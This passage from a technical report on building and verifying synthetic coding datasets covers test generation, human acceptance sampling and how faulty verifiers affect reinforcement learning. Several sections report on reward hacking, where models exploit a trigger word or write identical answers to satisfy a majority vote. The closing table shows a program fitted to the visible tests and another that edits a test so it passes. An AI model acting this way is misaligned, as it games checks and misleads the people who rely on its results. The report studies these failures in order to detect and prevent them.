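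The choice of test inputs matters as much as the slow program. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose among 64 candidate programs by how well their outputs agreed. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 of the official test inputs led to better choices than 64 random ones. A developer can often test every small input instead of choosing among them. For example, there are only 780 lists of one to four whole numbers between −2 and 2. Testing small inputs won't show whether the fast program is fast enough, or whether it fails on very large numbers. It also won't expose a misreading, because the slow version of the discount program would contain the same condition as the original.

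A property-based test can check a program without knowing the right answers. It generates many inputs and checks something that must hold for all of them, such as that a sorted list contains the same numbers as the original. A metamorphic test checks how the outputs for related inputs compare, such as that adding a road to a map never makes the shortest route longer. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025) argues that such checks use simpler logic than the program and are less likely to repeat its mistakes. *Solvita* (2026) similarly prompts a model for a checker that verifies an output directly instead of comparing it with a reference.

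Models can write properties that find real bugs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied such properties to ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Other people had separately reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and fixed 23. But these results don't show how often a model's properties expose errors in its own programs.

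The discount item shows two ways a property can fail. "An order never costs more than its listed amount" holds for both the right and the wrong program, so it doesn't catch the error. "A larger order never costs less" is false, though it sounds just as safe, because under the correct rule an order of 100 costs 100 and an order of 101 costs 90.90. A filter using it would reject the correct program. "Every order up to and including 100 costs its full amount" would catch the error, but a model that misreads "over 100" won't write that property.

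### Another model family

Models from different developers share fewer errors on average than samples from one model, though still many. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 functions, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. Opus then reviewed them in the same session or a fresh one, and three models from other developers reviewed them too. F1 combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of planted errors that the reviewer found:

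| Reviewer | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1–32.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8–29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same session | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0–27.0% |

The ranges cover reviews with and without the original request. Neither the other models nor Opus in the same session differed significantly from Opus in a fresh session. The same-session result seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' findings, but Opus had planted these errors deliberately rather than making them through misunderstanding.

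Combining Opus and GPT-5.4 reviews looked more promising. One fresh Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh Opus reviews found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The mixed pair would have found about 64% if Opus and GPT-5.4 had missed errors independently.

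On code, Opus in a fresh session had the highest F1, at 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 when it saw the request. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 led with 42.1% to Opus's 24.5%. A problem statement is more like a tutorial than code, so a second family might be most useful for finding flaws in statements. However, Song didn't test whether these differences were significant.

The data also have serious problems. Song excluded one Opus run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had produced the files, and couldn't check the other Opus records against the model's raw output. The program that counted the errors looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 reviews in the main Opus run were in English, so it may have undercounted what Opus found.

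Sion and April also tried GPT-5.5, a model from a second family, as the verifier. Its tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults. That rate was no higher than for the builder's own tests and about ten percentage points lower than for the fresh-context verifier from the builder's family. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so the cause could be GPT-5.5's ability to write tests rather than its family.

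Neither experiment shows whether a second family is worth adding, because both used planted faults. The main reason to add one is to catch a misreading that the writer's own family would repeat. To find out how often a second family does this, researchers would need to start with the writer's own mistakes, as Konstantinou and colleagues did, and compare test writers from both families. Gureja and colleagues' mixed results from training with several test writers don't answer this either. Until someone runs that comparison, the safest choice is a second model that has done well in a pilot and writes its expected outputs from the problem statement alone.

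### Accepted human programs

Contest sites accept submitted programs that pass their hidden tests. Accepted programs are strong evidence about what a problem means, because the people who wrote them read the statement without the model's help. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used accepted programs to build tests for 26,600 problems.

GPT-4o writes small test inputs directly and writes programs that generate larger ones. For questions with a few possible answers, such as yes or no, it writes a separate generator for each answer. It also describes plausible wrong or slow programs and writes generators for inputs that should make them fail. Up to eight human-written programs then run on every input. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline keeps the inputs on which they agree, along with the shared outputs. A quarter of the problems allow answers that differ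 in form, and for these GPT-4o writes a function to compare outputs. The model calls cost $0.23 per problem on average.

He and colleagues compared the resulting tests with the sites' own verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. These are the results for programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Tests | Precision, average | Precision, hardest problems | Recall, average |
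|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| He and colleagues, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| He and colleagues, all inputs | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

The last two rows separate the effect of the expected outputs from that of the inputs. Both test sets take their expected outputs from human programs, and both have high recall, so few of the tests are wrong. But when the only inputs were the small ones that GPT-4o wrote directly, most of the accepted programs were wrong. Human programs therefore prevent wrong expected outputs, whether the cause is a misreading or a gap in knowledge, but they don't reveal an overlooked case unless the tests include an input that reaches it.

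Precision also depends on which model writes the programs being tested. For GPT-4o's programs, the full tests averaged 93.2% precision, because fewer of those programs were wrong. This is another reason to check tests with programs from the model that will train on the dataset.

In training, the better tests helped somewhat. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with their tests and once with TACO's, and evaluated it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems:

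| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| trained with He and colleagues' tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

The gain in the last column is nine problems, and the gain in single attempts is under one percentage point. TACO's expected outputs also come from reference programs, so this is mostly a comparison of inputs.

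Fine-tuning the model on 5,000 of its own solutions lowered its single-attempt score from 38.5% to 36.0% when the solutions had passed the new tests, 34.0% when they had failed, and 32.8% when they were a random mixture. However, the model fine-tuned on passing solutions solved more problems within ten attempts, at 60.0%.

Newly invented problems have no accepted human programs, but a developer can mix in older problems that have them. Running the whole pipeline on the older problems, without giving it the human programs, provides an estimate of how often its expected outputs are wrong. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the models may have seen the older problems in training.

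### Why a model can't replace most of the human labels

The developer needs to know what share of the finished dataset is wrong. People could label a few hundred items while a model judges all of them, and the developer could use the labels to correct the model's verdicts.

Let s be 1 if an item is sound and 0 if it isn't, and let ŝ be the judge's verdict on the same item. With human labels for n random items and the judge's verdicts on those and N others, the corrected estimate of the share of sound items is

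$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \hat s \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{labelled}} (s - \hat s)$$

If the judge accepts 92% of the unlabelled items, and people accept three percentage points more of the labelled ones than the judge does, the estimate is 95%. The estimate is right on average, even if the judge is biased. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many labels such methods can save. They proved that if the labelled items are a plain random sample, no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than

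$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. This holds however many verdicts the judge gives.

They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half of the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. The developer then still needs at least half as many labels as without the judge. For a dataset, the evaluated model's accuracy corresponds to the share of sound items. If 95% of the items are sound, the limit applies to any judge that is right on between 50% and 95% of them. A judge that accepted every item would also be right on 95%, even though its verdicts would be useless for telling sound items from flawed ones.

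Most judges would save much less than half of the labels. Suppose 5% of the items are wrong, and the judge rejects 60% of those and 5% of the sound ones. It is right 93% of the time, but its squared correlation with the labels, ρ², is only 0.20, so 300 labels combined with the judge give about the same precision as 375 labels alone. If the judge rejected every wrong item and an equal number of sound ones, the 300 labels would give the same precision as 570.

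In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, using a model as a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. The proof allows a larger reduction if the judge is more accurate than the writer, for example because an answer is much easier to check than to find. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the writer could reduce the labels needed to as few as a quarter. But the developer needs labels to find out whether a judge is this good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a correction worked out for one model's answers may not hold for another's, so the developer needs new labels when the writer changes.

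The theorem concerns only the estimate of the error rate. A mediocre judge can still find many of the wrong items, and the developer can repair or remove them before the final check.

### The final acceptance check

The final check needs a random sample of accepted items, perhaps 300, and people who haven't seen the solutions or tests. For each item, a reviewer takes these steps:

1. Read only the statement and write down anything it leaves open.
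2. Choose several inputs, including any at a boundary, and work out the expected outputs. For a harder problem, write a slow, simple program.
3. Run the reference solution on those inputs and compare the results.
4. Compare the item's own expected outputs with the statement and investigate every difference.

An item counts as wrong if its reference solution gives a wrong answer or one of its tests expects one. Weak tests need a separate count, because a reviewer can't tell from the problem statement which wrong programs would pass. An attack like those used to audit SWE-bench is better for finding weak tests.

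If the reviewers find no errors in 300 items, the true error rate could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

In a dataset of 100,000 items, that still allows about 1,000 wrong ones. If the reviewers find twelve errors, the estimated rate is 4%. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for small proportions, gives the uncertainty:

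$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With an estimated error rate of 4% from a sample of 300 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3% to 6.9%, or 2,300 to 6,900 wrong items out of 100,000.

Both calculations assume that the reviewers notice every error. The developer can test this by mixing in items with known mistakes. If reviewers catch 80% of those, the upper bound after a clean sample rises from 1.0% to about 1.25%. The developer also shouldn't keep drawing samples until one is clean. At a true error rate of 1%, a sample of 300 is clean about 5% of the time, but at least one of ten samples is clean about 40% of the time.

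A single figure can hide a bad group of items, so it helps to split the sample by difficulty. Suppose that 60% of the dataset is easy, 30% is medium and 10% is hard, and that reviewers examine 100 items from each level:

| Level | Errors in 100 items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 0 | 0% to 3.7% |
| medium | 3 | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| hard | 9 | 4.8% to 16.2% |

The twelve errors give a rate of 0.6 × 0% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%, rather than the unweighted 4%, when each level is weighted by its share of the dataset, as in the sampling of rejected items. The developer might accept the easy items and have people examine more of the hard ones. Splitting the sample widens the interval at each level. A sample in proportion to the dataset would contain only 30 hard items, and the upper bound for that level would be 9.5% even if all of them were sound.

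Engineers spent 33 minutes per task on SWE-bench Pro. At that rate, checking 300 items would take about 165 hours of skilled work. Short exercises should go faster, and hard contest problems may take longer.

### When experts dispute the statement

Sometimes two careful reviewers expect different outputs and neither is wrong. One HumanEval problem is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another, but the problem description doesn't specify the result when the word is empty. The benchmark's reference solution returns true. Dai and colleagues had Qwen3.6-Flash write ten specifications in each of two languages. All ten in one language required true, while eight in the other required false, so a vote in either language would have looked decisive.

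If the two readings give the same output on every valid input, the dispute doesn't affect the item. Otherwise the statement needs a sentence that settles the case, as with the disputed discount item. A majority vote among the experts isn't enough, because a reader who follows the minority's reading would still fail the tests.

The item should still count as disputed in the sample after the repair, because the unexamined items probably contain similar ambiguities. The developer can then report two error rates. With twelve clear errors and nine disputed items among 300, the rate is 4% if the disputed items count as sound and 7% if they count as wrong. The interval for the 7% rate runs from 4.6% to 10.5%. If most of the disputes involve the same kind of wording, the developer can search the whole dataset for it, repair the affected items, and draw a new sample.

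## Training on tests that contain errors

A dataset that passes its final check will still contain some wrong tests. How much they harm a model in reinforcement learning depends partly on their number, but more on whether the same error recurs across them.

### Random errors

Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong program with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right one with probability ρ⁻, and each verdict is a fresh draw. A right program then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

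$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong programs and rejects 20% of right ones, the average reward is 0.1 for wrong programs and 0.8 for right ones, so J, the difference, is 0.7. GRPO trains the model using differences in reward between programs in a group, and these errors shrink the average difference between right and wrong programs to 70% of what it would be without them.

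GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average gap in advantage between right and wrong programs is J/σ. In a large group where half of the programs are right, the errors in this example reduce the gap by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4. If only one program in ten is right, they reduce it by 44%, from 3.3 to 1.9. Random errors therefore slow learning more on problems the model rarely solves.

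Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the effect over a whole training run. If p is the share of the model's programs for a problem that are wrong, and η is the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The wrong programs gradually disappear when J is positive, show no consistent change when J is zero, and replace the correct ones when J is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards. The model's accuracy on other problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

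The equation implies that errors slow training but don't change the final accuracy, as long as J is positive. Real training stops before reaching that point. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports some of the scores from Rad and colleagues' experiments. The model scored 20.8 when trained on tests without errors. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. So J explains much of the effect of random errors, but not all of it.

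At moderate error rates the loss can be small. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and reversed some of the rewards at random. The average score stayed within 1 point of the error-free run at error rates of up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. The loss can be greater for other models. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, even though J was still 0.4.

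A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − ρ⁺)/J. In the example above, an accepted program gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right programs then get an average reward of 1 and wrong ones an average of 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. The developer has to apply the correction after GRPO's own scaling, which would otherwise cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) reports small gains from a correction of this kind on APPS, a set of coding problems. One model improved from 9.0% to 10.5% and another from 8.6% to 8.7%. The method assumes that J is positive and that the verifier's errors depend only on whether an answer is right.

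### The same wrong program, rewarded every time

A test suite usually gives the same program the same verdict every time, so its errors don't average out over training. An average J for the whole dataset can hide these errors.

Suppose the model's programs for the discount item differ only in whether they discount an order of exactly 100. If the tests use only orders of 50 and 200, they accept both versions, so J is zero for this item. If the suite also expects 90 for an order of 100, it accepts every wrong program and rejects every right one, so J is −1. If 95 of 100 problems have perfect tests and the other five have tests with a J of −1, the average J is 0.9. Random errors with the same average would slow learning slightly on every problem, whereas with these tests the model learns 95 problems at full speed and is trained towards the wrong answer on the other five.

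A weak suite can also give a wrong program an unusually large advantage. Suppose the tests use only orders of 50 and 200, and the model writes eight programs. Seven calculate the percentage incorrectly and fail. The eighth calculates it correctly but wrongly discounts an order of exactly 100, and it passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the eighth program gets an advantage of about +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight, and the others get about −0.38. A verifier with random errors could also reward this program once but would reject it most of the time, whereas the weak suite rewards it whenever the model writes it.

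In another group, the same wrong program passes along with two correct ones, while five fail. All three passing programs get an advantage of +1.29, so GRPO reinforces the wrong program as much as the correct ones. A sound test at 100 would raise the advantage of the two correct programs to +1.73 and lower that of the wrong one to −0.58. The weak suite therefore does the most harm when correct programs are rare, because the wrong one is then more likely to be the only one that passes.

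Experiments by Zhu and Kang, summarized by Gupta and Joshi, come close to the case where the model and its verifier share a mistake. Zhu and Kang trained models on mathematics problems after replacing some or all of the official answers with supposedly wrong answers from a model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 1.5 points lower with 10% of the answers replaced and 9.8 points lower with all of them replaced. These figures may understate the damage, since 16.4% of the replacement answers were in fact right. A correction for random errors failed on this data, even when it used the true error rates.

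### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted repeating errors in a verifier to see what models would learn from them. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a computer can always calculate the right answer. In each run, they added a rule that made the verifier wrong in one particular way. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, then measured how many new sums each model solved in a single attempt:

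| Error in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
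| accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

Repeated false negatives mostly delayed training, because a model can learn to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. A model can't adapt this way if a test rejects every correct program for a problem, as the bad discount test does. Egashira and colleagues likewise point out that a model can't learn from a subject area if the verifier rejects every answer the model gives there.

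Repeated false positives did much more harm. When near misses counted as correct, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. This made almost all the rewards in a group equal, so learning stalled.

The two trigger words had different effects because a model could earn the reward for "Certainly" just by starting its answer with that word, and it usually still did the sum. With "python", it earned the reward by writing something that looked like a program, but it made up the result, so training taught it to stop calculating.

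Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of answers that contain trigger t, and A* is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give. If the conditional advantage C(t) is negative, answers with the trigger are worse than average. The researchers calculated C(t) for many three-word phrases and trained 51 models, each with a different phrase as the trigger. The phrase "reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers. The model rewarded for using it ended up repeating its instructions, and its accuracy was 2%. "Let me verify" had nearly the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of the initial answers. In that run, the model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. False positives therefore did the most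 damage when they rewarded a common behaviour that was associated with wrong answers.

The initial error rate predicted the results poorly. In one experiment, accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below, reduced the number of errors at the start but made the results worse, especially for OLMo. The results also depended heavily on whether the error occurred every time. When "python" earned an undeserved reward only half the time, the models didn't learn to exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

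Using a correct verifier in one of every ten steps also largely prevented the plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every other step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The main results were similar for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, so they don't seem peculiar to small models.

### Loose tests in a real coding dataset

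In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang studied naturally occurring errors. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of each model on the same 250 MBPP tasks. One version's rewards came from the original tests, about three per task, while the other's came from MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, trained for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang repeated the experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

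Before training, Zhang audited the original tests by having the model write 16 programs for each task. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing its original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

This simple audit predicted where training would reward false positives, with a Spearman correlation (1 means identical rankings) of 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama. When Qwen trained on the original tests, 45.9% of its rewarded programs for tasks the audit had flagged as leaky failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% for the other tasks.

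A program can fail the extra tests and still be right. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded Qwen programs that failed them and judged 47.6% wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. In many of the other cases the tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs that the task didn't allow. An audit that treats every failed test as a bug can therefore considerably overstate the problem. The first version of the review rules had put the figure at 69%.

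These errors hardly affected the score on the 292 tasks that Zhang had kept out of training. The Qwen models trained with the extra tests did 0.20 points better, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. But rewards during training were 8.37 points higher with the original tests, so a developer who looked only at rewards would have thought that the model trained on the weaker tests was much better.

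### How wrong rewards can leave the average unchanged

Most of the rewards in Zhang's experiment went to correct programs. About 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones, and only about half of those were actually wrong. Correct programs often passed in the same group as wrong ones and received the same advantage. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, depending on the model, every passing program failed the extra tests, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed them.

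The wrong programs also had little in common that could carry over to other tasks. On the task with the most persistent false positives, Zhang found 55 truly wrong programs, all different. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and the share of false positives didn't grow during training. It didn't grow in longer runs of 800 steps either, although the evidence is much stronger for DeepSeek than for Llama. So training on these tests seems to have rewarded errors the models already made, but not to have taught them a new habit.

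The main difference from the planted errors is probably that writing "python" earned a reward on every sum, so a model could learn it once and use it everywhere, while a wrong boundary in one MBPP task earns a reward only on that task. Training also raised Qwen's held-out scores by less than 3 points with either set of tests, so even quite harmful tests could have lowered the scores by only a few points unless they made the model worse than it was before training.

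The experiment used small models and short programs, and the longer runs used the same 250 tasks. A larger model might learn a pattern in the errors that these models did not. The gap was also too small to measure precisely with five seeds, and Zhang estimates that a true gap of up to about 1.5 points could have gone unnoticed.

MBPP's original tests are mainly too lenient, but tests in a synthetic dataset can also expect wrong results and reject correct programs. The SWE-Gym training runs suggest that this second kind of error does more harm, since the audited tasks gave scores more than 2 points higher. A dataset from one model family could also repeat the same misreading many times. If hundreds of items treat "over" as "at least", a model can learn this once and earn rewards on all of them, much as it could with "python". This is the most worrying case for developers of synthetic data,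 but neither Egashira and colleagues nor Zhang tested it.

Zhang's audit requires few enough resources to run before any training, and it can show which test suites to repair. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 suites. But the audit requires a second, better suite. If the same model family writes both suites, the audit will miss any mistake that they share.

### Rewards from the model's own majority vote

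In the cases so far, the tests stay fixed during training. Some methods replace the tests with labels taken from the current model's own answers. The model answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1.

For any one question, this method pushes the model towards whichever answer is already the most common. If five of eight answers share a mistake and the other three are right, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.77 and each right one gets −1.29. The next time the model sees the question, the wrong majority will probably be larger.

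A high share of correct rewards can conceal the problem. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong answers didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly received no reward. For example, if a model gives eight wrong answers and only two of them match, those two become the majority and six of the eight rewards are correct. But training reinforces only the two matching wrong answers, each with an advantage of +1.73.

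In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with the official answers. On two of the three training sets, its best score was also about as high. On DAPO, the third and harder set, it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the model trained with official answers kept improving.

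Rewards suddenly rose as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earns the full reward under a majority vote, because identical answers always match the majority. It would earn almost nothing against labels that the model couldn't change.

Shafayat and colleagues tested such labels by using the original model's majority answers and keeping them fixed. Training became much more stable and reached about the same performance. Restricting training to the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. Synthetic datasets resemble this fixed-label method when their expected outputs come from a vote before training. They avoid feedback between the model and its labels, but any mistakes in the original vote remain.

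Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, measured how much those mistakes can cost. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Labels used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (the model before training) | 38.0% |
| majority vote, updated during training | 42.2% |
| majority vote of the original model, kept fixed | 43.1% |
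| all answers, weighted by how common they are, with penalties for low agreement | 51.0% |
| official answers | 51.4% |

Keeping the labels fixed made little difference here, and on a smaller set of synthetic problems it gave a slightly lower average than updating them. Yu and colleagues' method, in the fourth row, did much better than either. It doesn't rely on a single majority answer, and it gives less weight to problems on which the original model's answers varied. But it can't detect a mistake that the model makes consistently, because the model's answers to that problem mostly agree.

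### When the majority is wrong

Majority answers are often wrong on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), which found that the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of the much harder AIME 2024 competition problems.

Liao and colleagues add evidence from running code to the majority vote. A model turns the calculation in each answer into a short Python program, runs it, and compares the result with the answer. An answer that passes this check counts several times in the vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy after training was 20.8% on AIME and 74.6% on MATH-500, compared with 15.8% and 73.0% using an ordinary majority vote. The method did better in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although several of the differences were small.

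The check helped even though it was unreliable. At most about 39% of the answers that passed were right, so giving those answers extra votes worked better than discarding every answer that failed. The Python interpreter checks the arithmetic independently, but a model writes the program. If that model misunderstands the question in the same way as the model that wrote the answer, the program's result will match the answer. When each model wrote its own checks, two of the three did nearly as well as with a separate checker, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost most of the gain.

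Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, found that training on majority answers can reduce accuracy from the start. They showed a model eight versions of the same chart, drawn in different styles, and fine-tuned it on its most common answer. Across five runs, the accuracy of the majority answer out of eight fell by 10 to 27 points on new types of chart, while the model agreed with itself more often. Training on the majority makes wrong answers more alike, so agreement becomes weaker evidence of correctness. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on charts, so the size of the effect may not apply to code.

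In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, official answers for 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

### Models that write their own tasks

In self-play, a model also writes new tasks as it trains. Absolute Zero, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses one model to propose and solve coding tasks. In one kind of task, the model writes a program and an input, a code executor runs the program, and the model predicts the output. In other tasks, it finds an input that produces a given output or writes a program that fits a set of examples. The model earns rewards for proposing tasks that it solves only some of the time.

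The executor independently determines what a program returns. Suppose the model proposes the program that discounts orders of 100 or more and asks for its output on an order of 100. The right answer is 90, because the program defines the task. If the task were to follow the shop's written rule, 90 would be wrong, and running the program wouldn't reveal the error. Absolute Zero avoids much of the problem of shared misreadings because its tasks hardly depend on a written description. Most synthetic coding datasets can't do this, because they are meant to teach a model to turn descriptions into programs.

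R-Zero, also from 2025, trains two copies of a model. One writes questions and the other answers them, and a majority vote among the answers determines the labels. The question writer gets the highest reward when the other copy's answers are about evenly divided. This keeps the questions challenging, but a vote is least reliable when the answers are divided. Both copies also start from the same model, so they are likely to share its mistakes.

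These methods have quite different outside checks:

| Source of the reward | Outside check | What the check can't catch |
|---|---|---|
| a majority vote, updated or fixed | none | any mistake that most answers share |
| Liao and colleagues' weighted vote | a Python interpreter, for the calculation | a misreading repeated in the checking program |
| Absolute Zero | a code executor, for what a program returns | a difference between a program and a written description |
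| R-Zero | none | any mistake that most answers share |
| tests written by a model before training | a code executor, for whether outputs match | a wrong expected output or a missing test |

The last row describes ordinary RLVR on a synthetic dataset.

### What to record during training

The most useful result to record is the score on held-out tasks, using tests written independently of the model family and not used to filter the dataset. The training reward can't replace this score, because it overstated the value of the weaker tests in Zhang's experiment and rose while accuracy collapsed in the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues.

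A small held-out set can be enough to detect a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, and used it to decide when to stop training. The best step was nearly the same for every benchmark they tried. Small differences are harder to detect. If a model solves 60% of 300 tasks in one attempt each, the 95% interval is about 5.5 points either way. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint, with several attempts at each, makes comparisons more precise. A developer who uses one held-out set to choose a checkpoint should report the final score on another, since the chosen checkpoint may have done well on the first partly by luck.

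Several other records help to explain a change in the held-out score:

- **Verifier errors:** the rates of false positives and false negatives on programs that the model writes at the start and end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend this because the rates can shift. In one run with majority-vote rewards, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.
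- **Groups with only wrong winners:** the share of groups in which every rewarded program fails the independent tests. If this share grows, the model may be learning to rely on the errors, whether or not it does so deliberately.
- **Results for each task:** the number of tasks that the model has learned to solve and the number that it can no longer solve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of label-free training in which models lost 21.6% of problems and gained only 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed level or rose.
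- **Repeated answers:** how often the model gives the same final answer to unrelated questions. A sudden rise is an early sign of the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw.

For the first two, the developer needs trusted tests for some of the training tasks and should use those tests only for measurement. A few hundred tasks are enough to follow a trend. Items from the final acceptance check are convenient because people have already worked out their expected outputs.

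It also helps to group the independent tests by the kind of mistake they detect. If the dataset often treats "over" as "at least", the average score may barely change, because few held-out tasks depend on an exact boundary. A separate score for boundary tasks would fall steadily as the training reward rises.

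## Telling reward hacking from ordinary mistakes that pass

If the training reward rises while the score on independent tests falls, the dataset's tests are probably accepting more wrong programs. The model may be making ordinary mistakes that the tests miss, or it may have learned to earn the reward without doing what the task asks (reward hacking), and the two problems need different fixes.

Some definitions of reward hacking don't separate it from ordinary mistakes that pass. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as training that settles on unintended solutions with a high reward, which could include an honest mistake. *The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive, in which the agent actively exploits something, for example by finding the original fix online. An ordinary false positive results from a fault in the tests.

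### Three wrong programs with the same reward

Suppose the discount item has tests only for orders of 50 and 200. A model could pass them with an honest attempt that gets the boundary wrong. It could also fit the program to the tests it can see, or interfere with the tests themselves:

| Program | 50 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 50 | 180 | 100 | 270 |
| honest mistake: discounts from 100 up | 50 | 180 | 90 | 270 |
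| fitted: returns 180 for an order of 200 and the full amount for any other | 50 | 180 | 100 | 300 |
| interference: never gives a discount, and edits the test at 200 to expect 200 | 50 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

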